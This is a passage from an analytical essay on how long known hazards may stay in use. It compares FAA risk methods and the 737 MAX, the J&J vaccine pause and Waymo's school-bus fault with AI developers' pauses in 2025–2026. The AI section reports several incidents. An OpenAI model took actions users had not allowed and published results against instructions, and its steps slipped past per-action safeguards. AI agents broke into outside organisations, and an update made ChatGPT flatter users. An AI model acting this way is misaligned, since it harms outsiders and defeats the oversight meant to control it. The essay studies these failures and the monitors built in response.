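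A revision date helps only if the company also decides in advance what happens if the date passes without agreement. The company benefits from delay if the old limit lapses or if it may keep expanding while it deliberates. Freezing its permitted number of users until someone outside the company approves a new limit gives it a reason to collect the missing evidence on time. Governments find frequent revision harder because, as Karnofsky points out, every change to a law means a new political fight. He suggests that laws could require companies to publish their risk practices and submit to outside audits, and leave the details to the companies. Companies could then change their limits without a new law, but the auditors would need the authority to object if the limits changed in only one direction.

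## How long a known hazard may stay in use: aircraft, vaccines and robotaxis

Even a company with a clear limit has to decide what to do while it repairs a known fault. Interim tolerance is the extra risk that a company or regulator accepts between finding a fault and fixing it. Suppose a fault in the health-advice chatbot adds two injuries per million sessions and takes three weeks to repair. If the company keeps the chatbot running at two million sessions a week, it accepts 12 more injuries.

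### How the FAA calculates interim tolerance

American aviation engineers quantify this risk with a method called TARAM. The formulas and values below come from a draft revision of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, which would replace the 2011 edition. The agency released the draft for comment in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025).

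Fleet risk is the number of deaths engineers expect from a fault over a given period. For faults that occur at a constant rate, it is

F × U × N × T × CP × FIR × EO.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| F | How often the fault occurs | Once per 10 million flight hours |
| U | Flight hours per aircraft per day | 8 |
| N | Aircraft affected | 400 |
| T | Period in days | 12,775 (35 years) |
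| CP | Chance that the fault leads to a crash | 10% |
| FIR | Chance that a person aboard dies in such a crash | 80% |
| EO | People aboard | 180 |

The example gives about 59 expected deaths over 35 years. Individual risk is F × CP × FIR, which leaves out the size of the fleet, the period and the number of people aboard. Here it is 8 in a billion per flight hour.

Engineers then compare both results with guideline values. For aircraft that carry at least 150 people, the draft gives these:

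| Decision | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Whether the fault is a safety issue | Three expected deaths over the fleet's remaining life, or an individual risk of 1 in 10 million per flight hour |
| How much fleet risk to accept before the repair | Three expected deaths, or one if the repair aims to prevent a second catastrophic accident |
| Whether to consider urgent action and cut back passenger flights | Individual risk of 1 in a million per flight hour |
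| Whether to stop passenger flights altogether | Individual risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |

The example is a safety issue because of its fleet risk, even though the risk to each passenger is far below the guideline. At 0.0046 expected deaths a day, the fleet would reach the limit of three expected deaths after about 21 months. If there had already been one catastrophic accident, the limit would be one expected death, which the fleet would reach after about seven months. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft with the same fault would reach three expected deaths in 54 days. A limit on fleet risk therefore shortens the time a fault may stay in use as a deployment grows, which a limit on individual risk alone would not do.

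For smaller aircraft, engineers count crashes, weighting each by the share of people aboard who die, with a limit of 0.02. That equals three deaths among 150 people, so a small aircraft with a known hazard can't stay in use longer just because it carries fewer passengers.

The FAA says its guidelines do not "limit or compel safety action". A review board decides and may consider other factors. Even when the risk before a repair is below the limit, the FAA wants operators to correct the fault as soon as reasonably practical. This resembles the ALARP rule, with a limit on the total harm that may be accepted before the fault is corrected.

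### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia. Investigators found that MCAS, a new flight-control system, had pushed the nose down, apparently because of faulty data about the aircraft's angle. FlightGlobal reports that the FAA issued an order on 7 November requiring airlines to tell pilots about the recovery procedure. The order didn't mention MCAS. The fleet kept flying while Boeing worked on new software.

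On 3 December 2018 the FAA completed a risk analysis, known as a TARAM, that projected 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years if nobody corrected the fault. On 10 March 2019 a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA that August, said the agency had done the December analysis to help determine how quickly Boeing should have to fix MCAS. By that account, the FAA assumed the planes would keep flying in the meantime. Boeing said its own analysis agreed with the FAA's and that both had followed the established process.

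### Why a few more months looked tolerable

Most of the 15 projected fatal crashes lay far in the future, because the FAA expected 4,800 aircraft to fly over the life of the programme. If the fleet numbered 4,800 throughout, the projection would mean one crash every three years. Only about 350 aircraft were in service in the winter of 2018–19. At the same rate per aircraft, a fleet of that size would have one crash every 40 years.

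The chance of a crash in the four months between the warning to pilots and the second accident was therefore about 1 in 120. The two MAX crashes killed an average of 173 people each, so the expected number of deaths was about 1.5. This is within the 2025 draft's ordinary limit of three, but above its limit of one for preventing a second catastrophic accident. The fleet would have reached the stricter limit around the end of January, more than five weeks before the crash in Ethiopia. The FAA was using the 2011 edition at the time, so these figures illustrate the method rather than reconstruct officials' calculations.

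The draft also points out that when a fault occurs at a constant rate, "the mere passage of time" doesn't make it more urgent. The risk on any one day stays the same, but if the repair is repeatedly postponed by a month, the expected deaths continue to add up, even though no month looks worse than the last. The limit on the total protects passengers only if nobody resets the count when the schedule changes. The draft requires the review board to agree before a repair programme exceeds the limit.

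### One crew in a hundred

The projection depended heavily on how pilots would react. The FAA assumed that 1% of crews would fail to carry out its order. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House transportation committee, described this as assuming that 99 out of 100 crews would react correctly within ten seconds to a "cacophony" of alarms and alerts (Polek, 2019, *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*).

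The formula multiplies its terms, so expected crashes rise in proportion to the share of crews who fail. The table keeps everything else in the FAA's projection the same, and its last two columns are for 350 aircraft in service.

| Crews who fail | Crashes over 45 years | Chance of a crash in four months | Time until three expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 0.8% | 8 months |
| 5% | 77 | 4% | 7 weeks |
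| 10% | 154 | 8% | 25 days |
| 50% | 770 | 34% | 5 days |

An engineer who was unsure of the 1% figure should have estimated a much higher risk than the one in the first row. If she was 90% confident in the figure but thought there was a 10% chance that half of all crews would fail, she would have put the chance of a crash within four months at about 4%, five times the FAA's estimate. About four-fifths of that 4% comes from the possibility that half of all crews would fail.

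The FAA had little basis for confidence in such a number. In The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, former FAA safety engineer Robert Jones described a different TARAM analysis. He had asked several FAA pilots how often crews would respond wrongly to a particular failure, got hugely varying answers, and settled on 1 in 100. He said the method takes something qualitative and "makes it look quantitative". For the MAX, the FAA began asking Boeing detailed questions about MCAS only in early January 2019, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*. A month earlier, the agency had already estimated how pilots would cope with the system.

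The MAX's actual crash rate was also far higher than the FAA had projected. The statistician Arnold Barnett, quoted by the aviation blog Grams Luftfartsblogg (2019), noted that the MAX had two fatal crashes in two years with an average of about 200 aircraft in service. At that rate, a fleet of 4,800 would have 24 crashes a year, about 70 times the FAA's projection.

Barnett's comparison benefits from hindsight, because nobody knew in December that there would be a second crash. It also includes the first crash, which came before the warning to pilots. But even the first crash was hard to reconcile with the projection. If the fleet had grown steadily, it had flown for about 250 aircraft-years by then, and at the FAA's rate the expected number of crashes over that time was 0.02. For the projection to be right, either the Lion Air crash was very bad luck or the warning had to make the aircraft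 many times safer. Under the 2025 draft, engineers are to compare their results with the historical record, and this comparison would have given the FAA good reason to doubt the 1% figure.

The draft's guideline for stopping all passenger flights would not have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. Industry officials estimated that the MAX had about two catastrophic accidents per million flights before its grounding, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted as ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. If flights last two hours and everyone aboard a crashed aircraft dies, that is a risk of 1 in a million per flight hour. This is the draft's level for considering urgent action, and its level for stopping all passenger flights is ten times as high.

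### What the National Academies criticised

After the crashes, Congress ordered an independent review, the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). It found that engineers using the methodology (TARAM) rely on what pilots and maintenance crews do but have "no mechanism" for properly assessing how reliable those people are. Nuclear industry analysts, by contrast, break an operator's response into small tasks, estimate the error rate for each from data such as simulator sessions, and adjust it for stress, fatigue and training. When the FAA lacked data on how likely a fault was to end in a crash, it mainly used engineering judgement.

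The review also criticised how officials used the results. Their guidance considered only a single best estimate of the risk, so officials could treat an estimate with an uncertainty range extending well above the guideline the same as one with a narrow range below it. The National Academies recommended special care when the range includes the guideline, either by collecting more data or by relying more on safety margins and backup systems. They found no documented process for independently reviewing the analyses or the decisions based on them. The FAA had only one recognised expert in the method.

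The FAA's 2025 draft responds to some of this. It recommends calculating the risk with both high and low values when an input is very uncertain, as human reliability typically is. But it advises engineers to vary only one or two inputs, although the review had criticised the FAA for testing assumptions one at a time. The draft also forbids deliberately cautious estimates, on the grounds that exaggerated risks divert resources from real ones. That makes sense for ranking a long list of minor faults, but it is less convincing when an aircraft has just crashed and a wrong estimate could lead to another 150 deaths.

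The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA followed its process after the crashes, HSToday reports. After the second crash, some FAA engineers urged an immediate grounding, but senior officials overruled them and waited for more detailed flight data, according to FLYING. The first data arrived on 11 March but were not detailed enough to compare with the Lion Air crash. The FAA therefore required strong evidence of a common cause before it would stop flights, even though two new aircraft of the same type had crashed within five months. A grounding could have given it time to establish whether the crashes shared a cause.

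### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine

American health officials acted much faster over the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine. On 13 April 2021 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a pause after six women developed a rare kind of blood clot. They ended the pause ten days later, when they knew of 15 cases. In May 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take another one. By then it had confirmed 60 cases, nine of them fatal.

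| Decision | Cases | Doses given | Cases per million doses | What counted as a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 6 | 6.8 million | 0.9 | Clots in the veins that drain the brain, with low platelets |
| Restart | 15 | About 8 million | 1.9 | Clots in the brain or elsewhere, with low platelets |
| Restriction | 60 | 18.6 million | 3.2 | The same |

The table uses two case definitions. The first six patients all had clots in the brain, while the later counts used a broader diagnosis, thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome. Twelve of the 15 patients known at the restart had clots in the brain, a rate of 1.5 per million, so the broader definition explains less than half of the rise between the pause and the restart. Symptoms usually took a week or two to appear, so many recipients counted on 13 April had not yet had time to fall ill. Doctors were also more likely to recognise and report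 the syndrome once they had heard about it.

Officials restarted the vaccinations when the known rate of clots was twice as high as when they had stopped, so they were not applying a fixed threshold to that rate. They had used the pause to learn what the danger was and how to manage it. They warned doctors against treating these clots with heparin, a common anti-clotting drug that could make them worse. They found that the rate was about 7 per million among women aged 18 to 49 and below 1 per million among older women. When they restarted, they warned of the risk to younger women but judged that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed it.

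The pause directly prevented few clotting cases. In the six weeks before it, people received an average of about 160,000 doses a day. Ten more days at that pace would have meant 1.6 million doses and, at the rate known in 2022, about five cases and slightly less than one death. Officials had to weigh that benefit against infections among people who went unvaccinated for longer. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines limited those infections, but the Johnson & Johnson vaccine needed only one dose, which made it useful for people who were hard to reach twice.

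### Did the pause cost public trust?

The most common criticism of the pause is that it frightened people away from vaccination. In YouGov polls, the share of Americans who considered the Johnson & Johnson vaccine safe fell sharply, while the shares for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines changed little. Given the timing, the pause very probably caused much of that fall. Some of the fall was a reasonable response to evidence that this vaccine had a serious side effect that the others did not have. The FDA later reached a similar view.

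The broader claim, that the pause reduced vaccination as a whole, is harder to establish. The Johnson & Johnson vaccine accounted for less than 5% of the doses given in the United States before the pause. Daily vaccinations there peaked in mid-April 2021 and then declined, which fits the claim. But many of the people keenest to be vaccinated had already had a dose by then, so demand would probably have fallen anyway. Comparing the weeks before and after the pause can't separate the two effects.

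Critics also need to compare the pause with what would have happened without it. News of the six cases would probably have come out, and the public might have trusted officials less if they had known about the clots and said nothing. Officials could have issued a warning without a pause, as the FAA did for the MAX. That might have preserved more confidence in the vaccine, but more people would have been receiving doses while doctors were still learning how to treat the clots. There is evidence that people lost trust in this vaccine, but the effect on vaccination in general is uncertain.

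### Robotaxis and school buses

In the autumn of 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle safety regulator. Waymo had designed the cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, some cars stopped for a school bus but then drove on because the software wrongly classified them as blocking it.

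| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September | First known case |
| October | Engineers identify the fault |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides to send out a repair ahead of the normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | All 3,067 vehicles receive it |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

The recall took nothing out of use. Waymo had finished installing the repair two weeks before it decided on the recall, and the filing describes no interruption to service. The cars carried passengers throughout the eight weeks between the first known case and the last update. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

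The school district in Austin, Texas, had a different count. It told the regulator about 19 violations, five of them after Waymo reassured the district about its software updates in a letter of 5 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. In one case, a pupil who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road, CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports. The district said Waymo refused its request to stop operating during pick-up and drop-off times.

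Waymo defended itself by comparing its cars with human drivers. Its safety board considered how often people illegally pass school buses, and its chief safety officer said that Waymo had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). If that figure is right, replacing every Waymo with a human driver for eight weeks could have injured more pedestrians. But the district asked for a pause only during two hours each morning and afternoon on school days, about 12% of the week, and the cars could have kept their safety advantage for the rest of it.

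The repair was also incomplete. Education Week (2026) reports that violations in Austin continued after the recall. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, opened an investigation covering incidents there on 12 and 14 January 2026. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blamed. At least some of these may have had a cause that Waymo's account of the fault left out.

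Waymo could restrict its service quickly when it chose to. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty cars detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed, but drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo introduced restrictions the same day for times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. It was still developing a final repair when it filed the recall on 6 May. A taxi company probably loses less business by avoiding floods than by avoiding the school run, but the filing makes it hard to argue that a temporary restriction around schools was technically impossible.

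### Comparing the three decisions

| | 737 MAX | Johnson & Johnson vaccine | Waymo and school buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the first evidence | Warning to pilots | Ten-day pause | Software repair without a pause |
| Alternatives | Other aircraft, subject to spare capacity | Two other vaccines | Human drivers |
| Speed of repair | New software still awaiting approval nine months after the grounding | Warning and treatment advice in ten days, with the vaccine unchanged | 18 days from decision to last update, but violations continued |
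| Who bore the risk | Passengers and crew | Recipients, especially younger women | Children outside the cars |

Whether a pause would reduce harm depends mostly on what people would use instead. If a faulty system does more harm each week than the alternative, pausing it reduces harm however long the repair takes. The vaccine was the clearest case for a pause because most people could get another one that did not cause these clots. Passengers could also fly on older aircraft with a much better record, though a grounding would have cancelled some flights. Waymo had the best argument for continuing because human drivers also hit pedestrians, but that argument was weak around school buses.

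A fast repair reduces the harm from pausing as well as the harm from continuing, so it cannot by itself justify keeping a system in use. A company that expects a repair to take two weeks can expect to lose only two weeks' income by pausing, and if the repair takes longer, its users are not exposed to the fault in the meantime. Waymo's quick update shortened the period of danger only to the extent that it worked. A company that keeps a system running on the promise of a repair should set a date or a total amount of harm at which it will stop. If the repair doesn't work, it should keep counting time or harm from the first failure.

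Some of the people at risk could protect themselves much more easily than others. After vaccinations resumed, a woman of 30 could read the warning and choose another vaccine. A passenger on a MAX in January 2019 could have avoided the aircraft, but the warning to pilots did not name the system involved. A child getting off a bus in Austin had no choice about the robotaxi behind it, and her school district could only ask the company to stay away.

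## How AI developers have paused and restarted, 2025–2026

American regulators grounded the 737 MAX and recommended pausing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. In the main AI cases of 2025 and 2026, the developers themselves decided when to stop and restart. Most of these stops affected tests, training or planned releases, and only one removed something the public was already using.

| Case | What happened and who noticed | Limit stated in advance | What the developer stopped | For how long | Restart condition |
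|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | ChatGPT flattered its users; users and OpenAI noticed | None published | Public use of the update | Permanently | None, because the earlier version came back |
| OpenAI's long-running model, reported July 2026 | It took actions its users had not allowed; OpenAI noticed | None published | Internal use | Not stated | New safeguards did better in a replay of past failures |
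| Anthropic's cyber tests, July 2026 | Claude models broke into three organisations; Anthropic found this in its records | None published | Outside cyber tests and some riskier training | Several weeks for the training | Not stated |
| OpenAI's Astra, August 2026 | Other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which noticed; OpenAI also worried about Astra's hacking ability | Partly, as a capability level | Part of Astra's training | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Better isolation and monitoring of tests |
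| OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot; OpenAI noticed | None published | Training and evaluation | Not stated | OpenAI's confidence in added safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour | None published | Planned October release | No end date | Not stated |
| Anthropic's new models, November 2026 | Anthropic wanted better protection against misuse | None published | General release of some models | No end date | Misuse detection and prevention reach a higher standard |
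| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | No incident, according to Anthropic | None published | Start of training | At least six weeks | Satisfactory safety and security progress by January |

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because its standard tests looked good and users in a trial liked the new version. After two days of monitoring and complaints, OpenAI decided to withdraw the update. On 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

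The trial measured user ratings, and people tend to like flattery, so a stopping rule based on those ratings would have counted the fault as an improvement. A larger trial would only have made that result look more certain. The testers' unease was a better reason to stop, though nobody had quantified it. OpenAI said afterwards that it would let such concerns block a release even when it couldn't measure them precisely.

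OpenAI could withdraw the update easily because it ran the model on its own computers and could restore the version people had been using the week before, but most of the later cases were harder.

### The long-running model, step by step

The clearest published case of learning by deployment involves a model that only OpenAI's staff could use. It can work on one problem for hours or days without supervision, and it disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI had designed its existing safety tests for models that do shorter tasks.

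Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. OpenAI writes that this one often kept trying and sometimes did things its user had not allowed. Some of its steps looked harmless individually, so safeguards that judged single actions missed their combined effect. In one case, the model followed the task's general instructions and published a result on a public website, although its user had told it to report only within the company. OpenAI took the result down quickly, but several outsiders had already used it in their own work. The leak did no evident damage, but it shows that a model can affect outsiders before its release and that a pause may come too late to reverse the effect.

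OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, having found that its models became worse at this in long sessions.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can halt it.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model was doing.

The monitor gives each session its own stopping rule. When it halts a session, the user examines what happened and may let the model continue if the alarm was false. The person deciding whether to restart therefore knows the task but also wants it finished.

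OpenAI tested the new system by re-running a small set of the internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI says the ones they missed were all of low severity. The company then restored limited access. Several weeks later, on 20 July 2026, it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since restoring access.

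The case meets the conditions for learning from bounded harm better than most, because few people had access, OpenAI was monitoring them, and it could switch the model off. The evidence for restarting is harder to judge, because OpenAI doesn't state how many tasks it replayed, what share of unwanted actions the safeguards caught, or what share it would have considered enough. If it replayed 30 tasks and saw no serious miss, the true rate of serious misses could still be as high as one in ten tasks, by the rule of three. The model also behaves differently each time, so a failure might not have recurred in the replay even without the new safeguards.

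A replay also tests a repair only on the failures that prompted it, and the repair may miss similar ones. For this reason, the restart condition for the health-advice chatbot required safe answers to new questions too. OpenAI reports that better results on its incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in use, which partly answers this objection, but it gives no figures for that either.

Grading the missed actions by severity also required judgement. In one, the model issued a command that could have ended every program it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out. An assessor who graded near misses by the harm they could have caused might have rated this one as more than minor.

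Without a threshold, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the pause came early or late, or whether another company with the same evidence should have restarted. OpenAI says that its first safeguards were deliberately conservative and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards, but outsiders cannot check that claim either. OpenAI wrote the account itself and concludes that the experience supports iterative deployment, the policy under which it sells its products.

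The day after OpenAI published this account, it announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The break-in showed that repairing one deployment had not protected OpenAI from failures elsewhere. It happened during a separate evaluation, so it doesn't show that the long-running model's new safeguards had failed.

### How long failures went unnoticed

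KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI's announcement. Hugging Face therefore noticed it before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the cause.

Other disclosures took longer. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. In September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google reported that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. A rule that halts testing after a break-in protects nobody during the months before the developer discovers it. Reviewing test records every week would probably have helped more than a stricter rule.

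Sometimes nobody can tell whose system should be paused. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. According to KTVU, the agents' tactics resembled those of OpenAI agents from about the same time, but Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. If each developer waits for proof that an agent is its own before pausing, none of them will pause after an attack that nobody can attribute.

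### Pauses in testing and training

After its July disclosure, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

In August OpenAI paused development of Astra, a model not involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Ruwitch reported in *OpenAI says it will slow its AI model development* that the company thought Astra might be able to carry out damaging cyberattacks without human involvement. OpenAI wanted to isolate its test environments better and expand its monitoring before resuming. The pause lasted two weeks, but the largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

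Of these cases, OpenAI's handling of Astra came closest to following a limit set beforehand. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities, already included a "Critical" level for hacking. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. Because the level was defined by capability, OpenAI could act before Astra had harmed anyone. On 1 September OpenAI classed Astra as Critical and said that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI narrowed access in response to the classification but did not end the project.

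Later that month OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links the pause to several security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites, and reported that OpenAI would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. In November the company cited the training pause as an example of its caution but did not say when training had resumed or what evidence it had required. On 28 September it also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

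Pausing training has one advantage over pausing use, because a company can keep studying its current model while it delays the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about aligning stronger ones. He considers current models an "almost endless gold mine" of such lessons. If he is right, the time gained by delay is worth more now than in 2023, provided companies spend it on safety research.

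### Anthropic's holds on release and training

Anthropic had already held back a release earlier in 2026. It had its Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company probably gave up much of a lead of several months. By October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had the ability, which suggests how long one company acting alone can keep such an ability out of general use.

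On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced two further pauses. Scripps News describes one as covering the general release of new advanced models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes it more narrowly, as covering some frontier models until Anthropic's systems for detecting and preventing misuse meet a higher standard. Models that the public already uses stay available.

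In the other hold, Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had raised the safety and security standards it requires before such training, was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continued. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

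The number of problems fixed, 18,000, measures effort but not how many problems remain or how serious they are. Both restart conditions depend on whether Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress. The conditions give staff a purpose for the delay, but two people with the same evidence could disagree about whether Anthropic had met them.

How much progress a company gives up in a delay also depends on how fast it is moving. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Suppose a model that took twelve months to develop in 2025 now takes six. In a six-week delay, Anthropic would give up as much progress as it made in twelve weeks a year earlier, but it would still finish the model in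 about seven and a half months.

### Why a promise to pause may not bind

A company will keep to a limit it set in advance only if breaking it costs more than pausing. Suppose a developer promised to pause a model for six weeks if it failed a safety test, and it has now failed. Pausing costs $60 million if the developer's main rival carries on and takes its customers, but $20 million if the rival pauses too. Breaking the promise has a 30% chance of being discovered, which would cost $100 million in lawsuits and lost trust. The expected cost of breaking it is therefore $30 million, so pausing is cheaper only if the rival also pauses.

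| Situation | Cost of pausing | Expected cost of secretly breaking the promise | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival carries on, 30% chance of discovery | $60 million | $30 million | Break it |
| Rival pauses too, 30% chance of discovery | $20 million | $30 million | Pause |
| Rival carries on, 70% chance of discovery | $60 million | $70 million | Pause |

The promise becomes binding if rivals make the same one or if outsiders are more likely to discover a breach. Developers have asked for rivals to make the same promise. OpenAI wrote in November that it often makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

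But the developer can also openly rewrite its promise. If the resulting criticism costs it $10 million, rewriting is the cheapest choice in all three situations. Better inspection does little to enforce a limit that a company may change whenever it likes, so a notice period would help more. If a looser rule took effect only after six months, the developer would have to complete its six-week pause under the old one.

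These figures are based on the assumption that the company cares only about money. Some staff and owners value a promise for its own sake, which can give the company more to lose by breaking it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He says he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. A company that attracts staff through its responsible practices could lose them if it breaks its word.

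Nobody has published good figures for the costs of pauses and delays. OpenAI says its September pause came at "a real competitive cost", and Amodei called Anthropic's delays costly. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the training delay in an essay, WSOC-TV reports. It's unclear how much the delay contributed to that rise, since the essay contained other news and the company had been listed for less than two weeks. But the rise doesn't support the idea that investors will always punish a company for slowing down.

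### Anthropic's revision of its pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, used to require the company to halt a model's training once the model crossed a set threshold, unless the company was sure the model was safe. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, replaced this requirement with more flexible responses, Semafor reports. The new policy relies on published plans for improving safety and regular risk reports. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

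Semafor gives two reasons for the change. A board member wrote that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

The executive's argument has some merit. If the most careful developer stops and the others don't, the least careful ones will lead, and the pause may make the world less safe. A fixed trigger also requires a test of whether a model has crossed it, and Anthropic had been unable to determine this for Claude Opus 4 when it released the model.

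However, the exception for competition could apply in most situations. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a lead of that size doesn't count as significant, the company would almost never have to pause, and the policy would require the least of it when competition and the temptation to cut corners were strongest.

Critics also doubt the promises that remain. Amodei writes that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". thezvi replies that Amodei gives no reason to think he would recognise that point if it came. The promise isn't a stopping rule in the sense used here, because it doesn't specify what observation would change Anthropic's belief. thezvi also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. His answer would show whether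 competition is his main reason for not stopping or whether he would object even if rivals stopped too.

Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) made a related criticism of Amodei's September plan. Anthropic committed to only one step alone, letting outside evaluators watch its work, while slowing down depended on other companies and governments. The November delay partly answers this criticism, since Anthropic slowed down alone. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

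Anthropic's six-week pause in 2026, which no promise required, shows that a company can pause without a fixed trigger, but it also weakens the argument for removing the trigger altogether. Competition is a good reason not to promise to stop for as long as a danger lasts, whatever rivals do, but Anthropic found that it could manage six weeks, so competition doesn't justify rejecting a short automatic pause. A company could commit to a pause of that length in advance, publish what it had learned by the end, and then decide whether to continue. The disruption would be limited, and the company would no longer have to choose when to stop while competing with its rivals.

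### What the November proposals would fix in advance

On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, also proposed limits in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Amodei outlined legislation, while Altman and Brockman proposed standards that developers would share.

| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
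| Who sets the limits | A qualified agency, under a law | Not specified, beyond shared standards |
| What the limits apply to | Models that reach set levels of capability | The same, and how far superintelligence may exceed people |
| What a developer must show | Safety and security that match the model's abilities | Sufficient safeguards, beginning with the ability to monitor the model |
| If it fails | The authorities may block training, internal use or release | Not specified |
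| Waiting period | 60 to 90 days | None |
| Values for the capability limits | None | None |

Amodei would require risk assessments when a company starts training a frontier model, uses it internally, or releases it. Today's release decisions come too late to prevent failures like those of the long-running model, which happened before any release. He also proposes independent tests and would let regulators block dangerous models. He prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power.

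### The waiting period

The most specific part of Amodei's proposal is the waiting period, which would limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. For 60 to 90 days, a developer could use a much more capable model for safety work but not to advance its next frontier models. An agency could extend the period. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version to give its researchers time to study a new model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

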